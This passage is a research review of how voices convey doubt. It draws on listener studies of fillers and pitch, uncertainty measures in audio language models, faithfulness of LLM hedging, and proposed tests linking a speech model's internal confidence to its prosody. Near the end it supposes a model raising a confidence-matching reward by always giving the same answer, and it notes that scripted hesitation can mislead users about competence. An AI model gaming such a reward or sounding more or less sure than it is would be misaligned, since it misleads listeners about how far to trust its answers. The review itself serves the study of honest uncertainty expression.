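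Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, tested whether listeners notice such cues. They recorded people answering general-knowledge questions and had listeners rate how likely each speaker was to know the answer. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came after a long delay or with a rising intonation. To isolate the effect of delay, Brennan and Williams edited recordings so that the response began after either one second or five. The same answer got a lower rating after five seconds, and a filler such as "um" lowered the rating more than a silent pause.

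For replies such as "I don't know", delays and fillers had the opposite effect. Listeners thought a speaker who hesitated first was more likely to know the answer than one who replied at once, perhaps because the hesitation suggested a search through memory.

A voice assistant can pause for reasons unrelated to its answer, such as a slow connection or the several seconds some cascades take to respond. If listeners judge it as they judge people, a delayed "Canberra" will sound less certain than an immediate one, and a delayed "I don't know" will suggest that the assistant almost had the answer.

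Fillers are also ambiguous. *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) lists 16 interpretations of "uh" and "um" from earlier research. Doubt is one of them, but speakers may also be searching for a word, holding on to their turn or being polite. According to *The Role of Fillers* (Barr, 2010), listeners may also expect a hesitant speaker to change the topic or mention something that is hard to describe. Some people also use fillers far more than others. Among 65 speakers of British English, Clark and Fox Tree counted between 1.2 and 88.5 fillers per 1,000 words, with a median of 17.3. An "um" from someone who rarely uses fillers probably means more than one from someone who uses them often, but a listener has to know the speaker to tell.

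### The contour of a doubtful word

People change their pitch, loudness and speed together when they answer questions, so it is hard to tell which of these a listener relies on. In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by flattening the pitch of made-up two-syllable words such as "bazin" and giving every copy a new random contour of pitch, loudness and duration. French listeners heard 880 pairs of these copies and picked the one in each pair that sounded more certain. In another session a week apart, they picked the one that sounded more like a lie.

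For each listener, the researchers then calculated

signature of doubt = mean(contour | judged doubtful) − mean(contour | judged certain)

This is the same difference of means that produces a steering vector, applied to sounds instead of hidden states. Words sounded doubtful if they began softly, were slow and rose in pitch toward the end. Greater variation in pitch and speed also made them sound doubtful. Average pitch had no reliable effect.

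The signature of lying was almost the same. When listeners heard a pair in both sessions, they treated the same word as the unreliable one 61.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is fairly high, since listeners who heard a pair twice in the certainty session gave the same answer only 69.9% of the time.

The researchers next applied the average contours to recordings of eight of the same made-up words and played the results to other listeners. Seventeen of the 20 French listeners rated the words with the "certain" and "honest" contours as more certain, and the other three showed no clear preference. English and Spanish speakers with no exposure to French gave similar ratings. In each group, the average ratings for the two kinds of contour were more than two standard deviations apart.

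Judgments of honesty depended on what listeners expected of the speaker. Goupil and colleagues told another 20 people that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing. Eight of them thought the doubtful-sounding speakers were lying, and seven thought the confident-sounding ones were.

### Doubt with nobody listening

Speakers may sound unsure on purpose, for instance to avoid embarrassment if they turn out to be wrong. In *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, Goupil and Aucouturier (2021) removed this motive by recording 40 people who were alone. After a made-up word flashed on a screen for 16 milliseconds, participants chose between two similar words, said their choice aloud and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

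The speakers' voices reflected their confidence even though nobody was listening. In confident answers, the pitch rose and then fell, while in doubtful ones it fell and then rose. Confident answers were also louder and slightly longer. The difference in length contradicts most earlier findings, so speaking rate may be a less dependable sign of confidence than intonation.

Goupil and Aucouturier also separated confidence from accuracy. Pitch at the end of the word depended only on how confident the speaker felt. Loudness, and pitch earlier in the word, also reflected whether the answer was correct, even among answers given with similar confidence. A classifier given only the pitch, loudness and duration scored up to about 60% at telling correct from incorrect answers, on test sets where half the answers were correct. People's voices therefore carry a little information about their errors that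 their own confidence ratings miss. The same may or may not be true of a speech-to-speech model, and this would need to be tested separately from whether the model sounds as confident as it claims to be.

### Three cues in a synthetic voice

A text-to-speech system can change one cue at a time in whole sentences. In *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022) trained such a system on unscripted monologues by an Irish man, with controls for average pitch and speaking rate. They generated eight sentences, such as "I think that's the more accurate version", in every combination of three filler, three pitch and three rate settings. Then 34 listeners rated the 216 recordings on a slider from "very hesitant" to "very confident".

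| Cue | Settings | Most confident setting | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | None, "uh" at the start, "uh" in the middle | None | 598 |
| Average pitch | 107, 122 or 147 Hz | 107 Hz | 99 |
| Speaking rate | 3.24, 3.57 or 3.84 syllables per second | 3.84 | 52 |

The F value compares the variation in ratings that a cue accounts for with the variation left over. A high F means the effect stands out clearly, but it doesn't give its size in points on the slider.

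The cues roughly added up:

rating ≈ baseline + effect of filler + effect of pitch + effect of rate

Fast, low-pitched sentences without a filler sounded most confident, and slow, high-pitched ones with "uh" in the middle sounded least confident. The effects of speed, pitch and fillers add up only approximately. For example, the difference between low and medium pitch was significant only when there was no filler.

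Fillers had the clearest effect, but the fastest speech was only about 19% faster than the slowest, and a wider range might have made rate more important. All the sentences began with "I think", so the wording of every version expressed some doubt. The delivery changed how hesitant this hedge sounded, which matters for a voice model that generates "I think" whether or not it is uncertain.

The effect of pitch seems to conflict with Goupil and colleagues' finding that average pitch made no difference. Kirkland and colleagues suggest this may be because their system sometimes raised the average by ending the sentence on a rise, since it could use any melody that reached the requested average. Listeners would then have been responding to the final rise, the same part of the melody that Vigneaux and Cole steered in CSM and Fish Audio S2.

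### Effects on trust and decisions

A person who hesitates before one answer seems less likely to know it, but a machine that hesitates regularly doesn't necessarily seem less competent. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025), people played a game with a speech agent, taking turns to describe pictures for the other to find. The agent used recordings of a synthetic voice, which spoke fluently for 30 players and began its descriptions with "uh" or "um" for 26.

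Both groups rated the agent's competence and dependability about equally before the game. Afterwards, the ratings had hardly changed for the hesitant agent but had fallen for the fluent one, so the hesitant agent was rated higher only because the fluent one had fallen short of expectations. Ratings of how human or flexible the agent seemed did not clearly differ between the groups.

Jacka and colleagues suggest that hesitation suited a game in which each player could see things the other could not. They had expected the opposite result and didn't interview the players, so this explanation is a guess. The fillers were scripted and did not depend on any doubt in the agent, but they still affected how competent people thought it was.

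Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *Voicing Uncertainty*, studied decisions instead of impressions. Their 218 participants decided on 12 nights whether to salt icy roads. Salting cost $1,000 of a fictional budget, and leaving the roads unsalted cost $3,000 if the temperature fell below freezing. With p as the probability of freezing, salting pays off when

p × 3,000 > 1,000, or p > 1/3

Participants either saw a chart of likely temperatures, read a forecast, or heard one of six synthetic voices speak the forecast. The written and spoken forecasts used the same words, including hedges such as "could potentially". The voices spoke the hedges and likelihood terms at 65% of normal speed and a slightly lower pitch.

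People who heard the forecast made fewer rational decisions than those who read it or saw the chart. They left the roads unsalted too often on some nights and salted them unnecessarily on others. Yet they were more confident in their decisions than the readers (85.5 compared with 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100), although they did not trust the forecast significantly more.

Slowing down for the hedges evidently didn't make people decide as well as they did from text. But every voice slowed down in the same way, so the experiment can't show what effect the slower hedges had. Memory was probably part of the problem, because listeners can't look back at a spoken forecast and only 12 people said they had written down the numbers.

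A direct test would use an assistant that is sometimes wrong and always uses the same words. One group would hear it hesitate when it was likely to be wrong, a second would hear it hesitate at random, and a third would always hear a steady voice. Researchers would then count how often each group acted on a wrong answer. Neither Jacka and colleagues nor Stokes and colleagues made this comparison.

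### Should a voice model sound unsure?

The argument for expressing doubt through tone of voice is that listeners hear it with the answer, before they act, and it takes no extra words. Listeners also seem to register it without trying. Goupil and colleagues played lists of made-up words to 40 people who had to remember them and did not know the experiment's purpose. The tone in which the words were spoken still affected how well people recognised them.

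The value of the warning depends on how well the tone tracks errors. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and it hesitates on 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. Then 60% of the hesitant answers are wrong (12 of 20), compared with 10% of the assured ones (8 of 80). If it instead hesitated on 20 answers chosen at random, about 4 would be wrong, which is the same 20% error rate as for all its answers, so the hesitation would give listeners no information.

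Even if the tone is a useful warning, people who learn to rely on it may check the 80 assured answers less carefully and miss the 8 errors among them. These would tend to include the errors a model makes consistently, since those answers carry no sign of uncertainty.

Another objection is that a hesitant machine imitates a state it doesn't have. Goupil and colleagues argue that in people the signature of doubt comes from mental effort, which affects the vocal folds and breathing. They compare it to shivering, which happens automatically in the cold but can also be faked. A speech model has no vocal folds, and it hesitates because of its training data or its developers' choices. A listener who imagines the model searching its memory may be wrong about the cause of the hesitation but still right that the answer is unreliable. If the hesitation doesn't track reliability, the listener is wrong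 about both. Jacka and colleagues warn that artificial hesitation could give people a false impression of an agent's competence in areas like healthcare, education and finance.

Listeners may also take doubt for dishonesty, because the two sound so similar. They may remember the wrong answer too, since people in the memory experiment recognised words spoken in a doubtful or dishonest tone slightly better than other words (sensitivity scores of 1.80 and 1.68). Goupil and colleagues tested memory only within seconds, so it is unknown whether a hesitant answer would also stay in memory longer.

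The cues may not work equally well for everyone. Goupil and colleagues found similar ratings among 12 speakers of other languages, including Mandarin and Japanese, but the group was small and many had some exposure to French. They call for tests with more speakers of tone languages, and of dialects in which plain statements often end in a rise, where a rise meant to convey doubt might sound ordinary. Fillers also differ between languages. According to Clark and Fox Tree, Spanish speakers say "este" and Japanese speakers say "ano", so a developer can't just add "uh" to every voice. Disfluency does seem to suggest doubt outside English. PsyPost's *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies* describes research with Turkish speakers, who watched videos of people giving directions.

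The choice of voice can also matter. Krahmer and Swerts found that both adults and children judged a child's certainty less accurately than an adult's, so a childlike voice might convey doubt less clearly. In an exploratory test, Stokes and colleagues found that listeners trusted forecasts less when they were spoken with Indian and Kenyan accents than with British and American ones. Listeners could therefore discount a correct answer because of the accent, even if the voice did not sound doubtful.

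## Whether the model's doubt about its answer reaches its voice

A hesitant tone can warn listeners about wrong answers only if something inside the model distinguishes them from right ones. In 2026, two teams compared ways of estimating how uncertain models are when they give text answers to questions about recordings. Both included the speech-to-speech model Qwen2.5-Omni.

### Signals of doubt in audio models

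*Walking Through Uncertainty* tests five measures on Audio Flamingo 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni. The researchers first had each model answer at a temperature of 0.1, a setting at which it nearly always picks its most likely words, and graded that answer. They then drew ten more answers at a temperature of 1, where the choice of words follows the model's probabilities, and calculated how much they varied. The simplest measure is predictive entropy,

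H(x) ≈ −(1/K) Σ ln p(yₖ | x)

where x is the recording and the question, and yₖ is one of the K sampled answers. Long answers have low probabilities even when a model is sure of their content, so a second measure divides by the number of tokens. Semantic entropy and its discrete version capture how far the answers differ in meaning. For the fifth measure, P(True), the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether the recording supported it, and compared the probabilities of "true" and "false".

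The table gives AUROCs for the larger Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Test | Discrete semantic entropy | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Predictive entropy | Predictive entropy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU (speech, sounds and music) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| MMAR (multi-step reasoning) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| MMSU (fine details of speech) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
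| SAKURA (reasoning in one or several steps) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| AQUA-Bench (includes unanswerable questions) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Audio-Hallucination (sounds that may be absent) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

On the first four tests, both versions of semantic entropy beat both versions of predictive entropy in all three models. On the last two, the ranking depended on the model. P(True) scored 0.89 for Audio Flamingo 3 on AQUA-Bench but 0.44 on Audio-Hallucination, which is worse than guessing.

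Grace and Wang got better results from the probability of the first token than from semantic entropy, but they had told their models to begin with the letter of an answer option, so the first token was the answer itself. A spoken reply often begins with a word like "It's", whose probability reveals little about what follows. When Grace and Wang removed the options from four of their tests, the models' average accuracy fell from 57.6% to 36.6%, and semantic entropy did best, with an average AUROC of 0.697. The highest entropy at any token of the answer scored 0.694, and the entropy at the first token about 0.68.

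Semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.697, so a voice that followed it perfectly would still make a wrong answer sound more certain than a right one in about 30% of comparisons. Using it would also delay speech, because the model must first draw ten extra answers. The highest entropy in a reply is known only when the reply ends. The first token gives a slightly worse estimate, but it is available before the model speaks.

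Both studies asked about the content of recordings, so much of the doubt may have concerned what the models heard. The AUROC fell by 0.101 on average when Grace and Wang withheld the recording but kept the question and answer options, and by 0.010 when they withheld the question instead. For a question about Australia's capital, the recording only has to convey the words and the doubt is about a fact, so text models are a closer comparison.

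### Doubt and hedging in text

Text models can express doubt through hedges such as "I think" or "probably", but these "do not reliably mirror the model's internal confidence", according to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). To measure the mismatch, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, calculated

F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |dec(Aₙ) − conf(Aₙ)|

for replies that make N claims A₁, A₂ and so on. A language model rates how decisively the reply states each claim, dec, from 0 to 1. The internal confidence, conf, is roughly the share of 20 further replies that agree with the claim. Suppose a model writes "It's Canberra", with a decisiveness of 1, but only 8 of the 20 replies agree. The confidence is 0.4, so F = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the model had written "It might be Canberra", with a decisiveness of 0.5, F would be 0.9.

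The score for a whole test gives equal weight to every level of confidence. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5, because its F at confidence v is v, and the average of v between 0 and 1 is 0.5. Without special instructions, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 over ten tests. They often sounded almost completely certain even when they were very unsure. The best of several prompts asking for honest hedging raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

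Even that is a weak result, because a model whose answers covered the whole range of confidence could score 0.75 by attaching the same medium hedge to every answer. Across the tests, average decisiveness rose significantly with average confidence in only two of the 16 models. One prompt that bears on speech let models use filler words to signal doubt. It raised the scores of five models by 0.02 to 0.08 compared with a basic request to express uncertainty.

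Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, analysed five commercial models and found that the relationship between words such as "certainly" and "might" and the correctness of the answers ranged from a perfect match to the opposite.

These comparisons assume that "probably" expresses the same level of confidence in a model's output as it does when people use it. But a model might use hedges in an unusual but consistent way. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. It assigned each hedge the model's average confidence in the sentences that contain it. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the value of "I think" is 0.8.

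The values of different hedges lay close together. Within a dataset, their standard deviation was typically 8% to 29% of their mean. The values also changed with the subject matter. When Liu and Cohan used values from one dataset to predict confidence on new questions, the average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. The order of the hedges seemed fairly stable across datasets, but when Liu and Cohan excluded sentences without any hedge, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. So whether a model hedged at all was more informative than which hedge it used. A Talker that took its tone from these hedges would get little more than a rough distinction between sure and unsure.

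Hedging and doubt are also partly separate inside the network. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, computed a difference-of-means vector between questions a model answered with heavy hedging and questions it answered firmly. Adding the vector made three text models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between hedging and semantic entropy averaged only 0.34 across three question sets and was 0.05 on one of them.

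Training can bring the two closer together. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, had models write a confidence score after each sentence and rewarded scores that matched the agreement among sampled answers. The models also had to predict how well their own scores would match. The researchers measured the accuracy of that prediction as

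Z = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)²

When a reply's scores matched better than average, that part of its training signal was multiplied by 1 + Z, so replies with accurate predictions counted more. A separate language model then turned the scores into suitable hedges.

On a revised version of the MetaFaith score, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. After the translation into hedges, they scored 0.82 and 0.83. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 0.77 for Llama but only 0.51 for Qwen. GPT-5 scored 0.61 with a MetaFaith prompt. The improvement carried over to ten tests, although this training used only 2,000 questions from one dataset. At least in text, then, a model can learn to report its confidence much more faithfully than current models do by default.

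### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured whether the pitch, rate or pauses of a speech-to-speech model vary with these signals. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) mentions intonation, pitch and hesitation as ways to convey confidence, but its experiments cover only written hedges. The closest finding in speech is that the model built by Qian and colleagues slowed down without instruction when it repeated a misheard sentence. The slowdown was a response to the dialogue, and nobody measured the model's uncertainty.

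The text-to-speech experiments can't fill this gap, because those systems have no answer to be unsure of. Their uncertainty about speech tokens mainly tracks errors in reading the text. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) averaged the entropy over each utterance's tokens and compared it with the share of characters that a speech recogniser transcribed wrongly. In 200 recordings of difficult texts by CosyVoice 2, the correlation between entropy and the logarithm of the error rate was 0.636. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, but in text-to-speech the word refers to omissions, repetitions, mispronunciations, substitutions or unintended continuations, according to *Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026).

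The same team then trained CosyVoice 2 to favor token sequences to which it already assigned high probability. This cut the entropy by up to 58%, and on the difficult texts it lowered the error rate from 13.72% to as low as 6.53% under ordinary random sampling. The training gave the system no new facts, so if the text says that Sydney is the capital, lower entropy only makes the system more likely to pronounce the false sentence correctly.

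In a speech-to-speech model, doubt about the answer could conceivably affect the Talker through the Thinker's hidden states and raise the entropy of its speech-token probabilities. But a rare name or an unusual sequence of sounds could have the same effect. Higher entropy also doesn't have to sound hesitant, since the probability might be divided among several readings that sound equally assured.

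### A test with fixed words

A decisive test needs a speech-to-speech model with public weights, in which signs of doubt can reach the part that generates speech. Qwen2.5-Omni and Moshi both qualify. Researchers would collect questions that share an answer but differ in how well the model knows it. For example, "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is home to the Royal Australian Mint?" are both answered by "Canberra", but the second is probably harder. For each question, they would sample ten answers and calculate the semantic entropy.

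The researchers would then force the model to write exactly "It's Canberra." each time, but let it generate the speech freely. This removes hedges, written fillers and differences in word order, while the hidden states can still differ. They would keep only questions for which "Canberra" is already the most likely answer. Otherwise, the voice might reflect a conflict between the forced answer and the model's preferred one instead of doubt. They would also use many answers besides Canberra, and repeat each question many times because the model samples its speech tokens at random.

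The features to measure are mostly those that convey doubt in human speech, such as pauses, slow speech and a rise in pitch at the end. Researchers should choose the main one in advance, because testing ten unrelated features at the usual 5% level would give them a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of finding at least one effect by luck.

The analysis would be a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to the measured feature:

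prosody = b₀ + b₁ · SE + b₂ · surprisal + b₃ · text-only prosody + effect of the answer word + noise

The coefficient b₁ measures how much the voice changes for each extra nat of semantic entropy (SE), with the other factors held constant. The second factor, surprisal, accounts for any extra stress the Talker puts on unexpected words.

For the third factor, a text-only voice reads the same transcripts, with access to the question and the answer but no hidden states. If it also sounds tentative after questions about the Mint, the text is enough to produce that tone. Ideally, this voice would be a copy of the Talker retrained without the hidden states, since an unrelated system might speak the same text differently.

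Semantic entropy and surprisal usually rise together, because a model that spreads probability over several possible capitals of Australia gives "Canberra" a lower probability. To separate their effects, the researchers need cases where one rises without the other. For example, all of a model's likely answers may name Canberra, with the probability split between "It's Canberra" and "The answer is Canberra". The opening word then has some surprisal although the semantic entropy is zero. Giving the model typed questions instead of recordings would remove uncertainty about what the user said.

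A stronger design would train two copies of the Thinker on different halves of a list of obscure facts. For each question, one copy would have been trained on the answer and the other would not, so differences in topic and phrasing would cancel out. The researchers would again keep only questions where the copy not trained on the answer favors the right one but is unsure of it.

In an example with invented numbers, the researchers test 100 questions whose answers the model knows, with an average semantic entropy of 0.10 nats, and 100 whose answers it doesn't know, with an average of 1.10 nats. They measure the change in pitch over the last word in ERB, where negative values mean a fall.

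| Voice (invented data) | Known | Not known | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-speech model | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Text-only voice | −0.45 | −0.27 | 0.18 |

The model's pitch falls 0.30 ERB less when it is unsure. The text-only voice shows a difference of 0.18 ERB on the same transcripts, so the text doesn't explain the remaining 0.12 ERB. If the answer's surprisal is also 1 nat higher for questions the model doesn't know, and each nat raises the final pitch by 0.05 ERB among questions with equal semantic entropy, then surprisal explains 0.05 ERB of that and leaves 0.07 ERB. The known and unknown questions differ by 1 nat of semantic entropy, so b₁ is 0.07 ERB per nat.

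This may still be chance. If the result for a single question, after these corrections, has a standard deviation of 0.6 ERB, the standard error of the difference is

0.6 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.085 ERB

which is larger than the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.07 ERB at the 5% level, the researchers would need

2 × (2.8 × 0.6 / 0.07)² = 1,152 questions in each group

where 2.8 is the standard constant for that combination. The real effect could well be small. *SPEARBench* (2026) found that the replies of speech-to-speech models have a much smaller pitch range than human replies, which leaves less room for doubt to show. A difference of 0.07 ERB is also tiny next to the 2.09 ERB that a question mark added in Fish Audio S2. If the researchers found such an effect, they would still have to ask listeners whether they could hear it.

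A follow-up that includes wrong answers should treat correctness as a separate factor, because loudness in people reflects accuracy as well as confidence.

### Changing the doubt itself

A clearly nonzero b₁ would show that the voice and the semantic entropy vary together, but some unmeasured property of the hard questions might affect both. The next step is therefore to change the internal signal while keeping the words the same.

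Researchers could record the hidden states that Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker receives for "It's Canberra." after an easy question, and again after a hard one. They would then generate the reply to the easy question with the states from the hard one. In Moshi, they would swap the backbone's state only where it enters the depth model, so that the text could not change. If the states carry doubt and the voice responds to it, the delivery should become more like that of the reply to the hard question.

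A whole hidden state also contains the topic of the question, however, and a voice might sound different when the topic is coins. To isolate doubt, the researchers would compute the difference of means, d, between questions with high and low semantic entropy, and exchange only the part of each state that lies along it. With d̂ for this direction scaled to length 1, the new state is

h′ = h + (h_other · d̂ − h · d̂) d̂

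If h = (3, 1), h_other = (5, 4) and d̂ = (0, 1), the result is (3, 4). The first number, which might encode the topic, stays the same.

The direction d could represent something other than doubt. One check is to make the same change inside the Thinker and let it answer freely. If its sampled answers spread over more cities, the change affects the doubt. If it keeps answering "Canberra" but adds "I think", the change mostly affects hedging. Ji and colleagues found a modest correlation between hedging and semantic entropy, so there is a real risk of confusing hedging with doubt. The researchers should therefore also compute a hedging direction and remove its component from d.

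Several controls would make the result easier to interpret. The researchers could try random directions of the same size and use a speech recogniser to check that the words are still intelligible. They could also generate "I think it's Canberra." to check that the Talker can sound less assured and that their measurements detect it. Another control is to repeat the regression on a model whose Talker receives only tokens. By the bottleneck argument, the Thinker's doubt can't alter the Talker's voice if the Talker's whole input stays fixed, so any apparent effect would point to a mistake in the analysis.

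If a probe could read semantic entropy from the Talker's input but the swap left the voice unchanged, the Talker would not be using information available to it, much as models often fail to respond to a tone of voice they can detect. If the swap had no effect but a much stronger push along d made the voice hesitant, the Talker could respond to doubt but would not do so in ordinary use. A developer might then be able to strengthen the link between doubt and voice.

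### Four ways to build the link

Developers could deliberately link the model's doubt to its voice by estimating its confidence and using that estimate to control the voice. They could do this at different points in the system.

| Method | What the Talker needs to receive | What needs training |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wording | The text of the reply | The Thinker |
| Speaking instruction | Text and a style instruction | A Talker that follows instructions |
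| Steering scaled by entropy | Text, plus a change to its hidden states | Nothing, once researchers have a vector |
| Training reward | Hidden states or another route for doubt | The Talker, and possibly the Thinker |

Hedged wording works with almost any voice, and it leaves a written record of the doubt. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues show that models can learn to choose hedges that fit their confidence. But in their method, a second model adds the hedges after the reply is finished, and many voice assistants begin speaking much earlier. Hedges are also vague. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% probability. The model could also undermine a hedge by rushing through "I think" as if it were only a polite phrase.

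A speaking instruction sets the tone separately from the wording. A program could read the model's confidence and request a plain delivery above 0.8, a slightly hesitant one between 0.5 and 0.8, and an openly unsure one below 0.5. These steps are crude, since an answer at 0.79 would sound like one at 0.51 but different from one at 0.81. The Talker might also not follow the instruction, just as the [very uncertain] tag failed to raise the final pitch in Fish Audio S2. *TASTE2* cites a benchmark of more than 100 vocal features on which even leading models did not control their delivery consistently.

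It is probably better to have an ordinary program choose the instruction than to show the model the score. When Grace and Wang gave audio models their own uncertainty scores and asked them to revise their answers, accuracy dropped by 10.4 to 12.3 percentage points. Asking the models to reason first increased the loss to as much as 23.6 points. These experiments were about answers, not tone, but they suggest the models had trouble using the scores.

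Steering allows finer gradations. A developer could add a vector v for hesitant speech in proportion to the semantic entropy:

h′ = h + k · SE · v

With k = 2, an answer with a semantic entropy of 0.33 nats gets a push of 0.66v, and one with 1.09 nats gets 2.18v. Ji and colleagues did something similar with written hedges. In Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting the hedging direction to fit the semantic entropy raised the average correlation between hedging and semantic entropy from 0.34 to 0.55. Confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3%, but refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9% and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%.

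With speech, the main difficulty is finding the vector v. A vector from recordings of hesitant people might also make the voice sad or quiet. In the melody experiments on S2, a push toward a rise usually produced a high plateau. Strong pushes can damage the words or build up from one token to the next, although moving the state to a fixed target could prevent the build-up. Sampling ten answers before every reply would be slow. A developer could instead estimate the semantic entropy with a probe on the Thinker's states, but the probe's errors would then affect the voice.

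A training reward would let the model find its own way of sounding unsure. Adapting the MetaFaith formula to speech gives

R = quality + λ (1 − |heard − internal|)

Here "heard" is a judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how sure the voice sounds, "internal" is the model's confidence, and λ weights the match between them. If the model's confidence is 0.4 and its voice sounds 0.9 sure, the bracketed term is 0.5. If the voice sounded 0.5 sure instead, the term would be 0.9.

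The model could raise this reward without becoming more honest. If training made it give the same answer every time, right or wrong, its internal confidence would be 1 and an assured voice would receive the full reward. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues added rewards for accuracy and for confidence that matches accuracy, and a speech version would need them too. A judge that relied on the transcript might give credit for the words "I think" and ignore how the voice sounded. Rewards for speech can also have other unintended effects. In experiments by Liu, Fang and colleagues, the reward was the probability of the token sequence. Each extra token lowers that probability, and some models learned to cut their recordings off abruptly.

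A reward also can't help a Talker that receives only text. Developers would have to pass it the confidence score or hidden states, or else train the Thinker to add pauses and fillers.

An inaccurate confidence score would undermine all four methods. If answers with a score of 0.9 are right only 60% of the time, a voice that sounds 90% sure will mislead listeners even though it follows the score exactly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found one source of inflated scores. Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The researchers recommend presenting the answer as the user's when asking a model to rate it.

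Developers can correct inflated confidence scores by grading a sample of answers and lowering the scores to match the observed accuracy. This helps on average, but it can't identify errors that a model makes consistently. The correction may also make the voice reflect the model's own state less closely. In *MetaFaith*, two methods meant to align confidence with accuracy lowered the faithfulness of written hedges from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. A developer may have to choose between a voice that reflects the spread of the model's answers and one that reflects how often such answers are right. The second would be more useful to listeners deciding whether to act on an answer.
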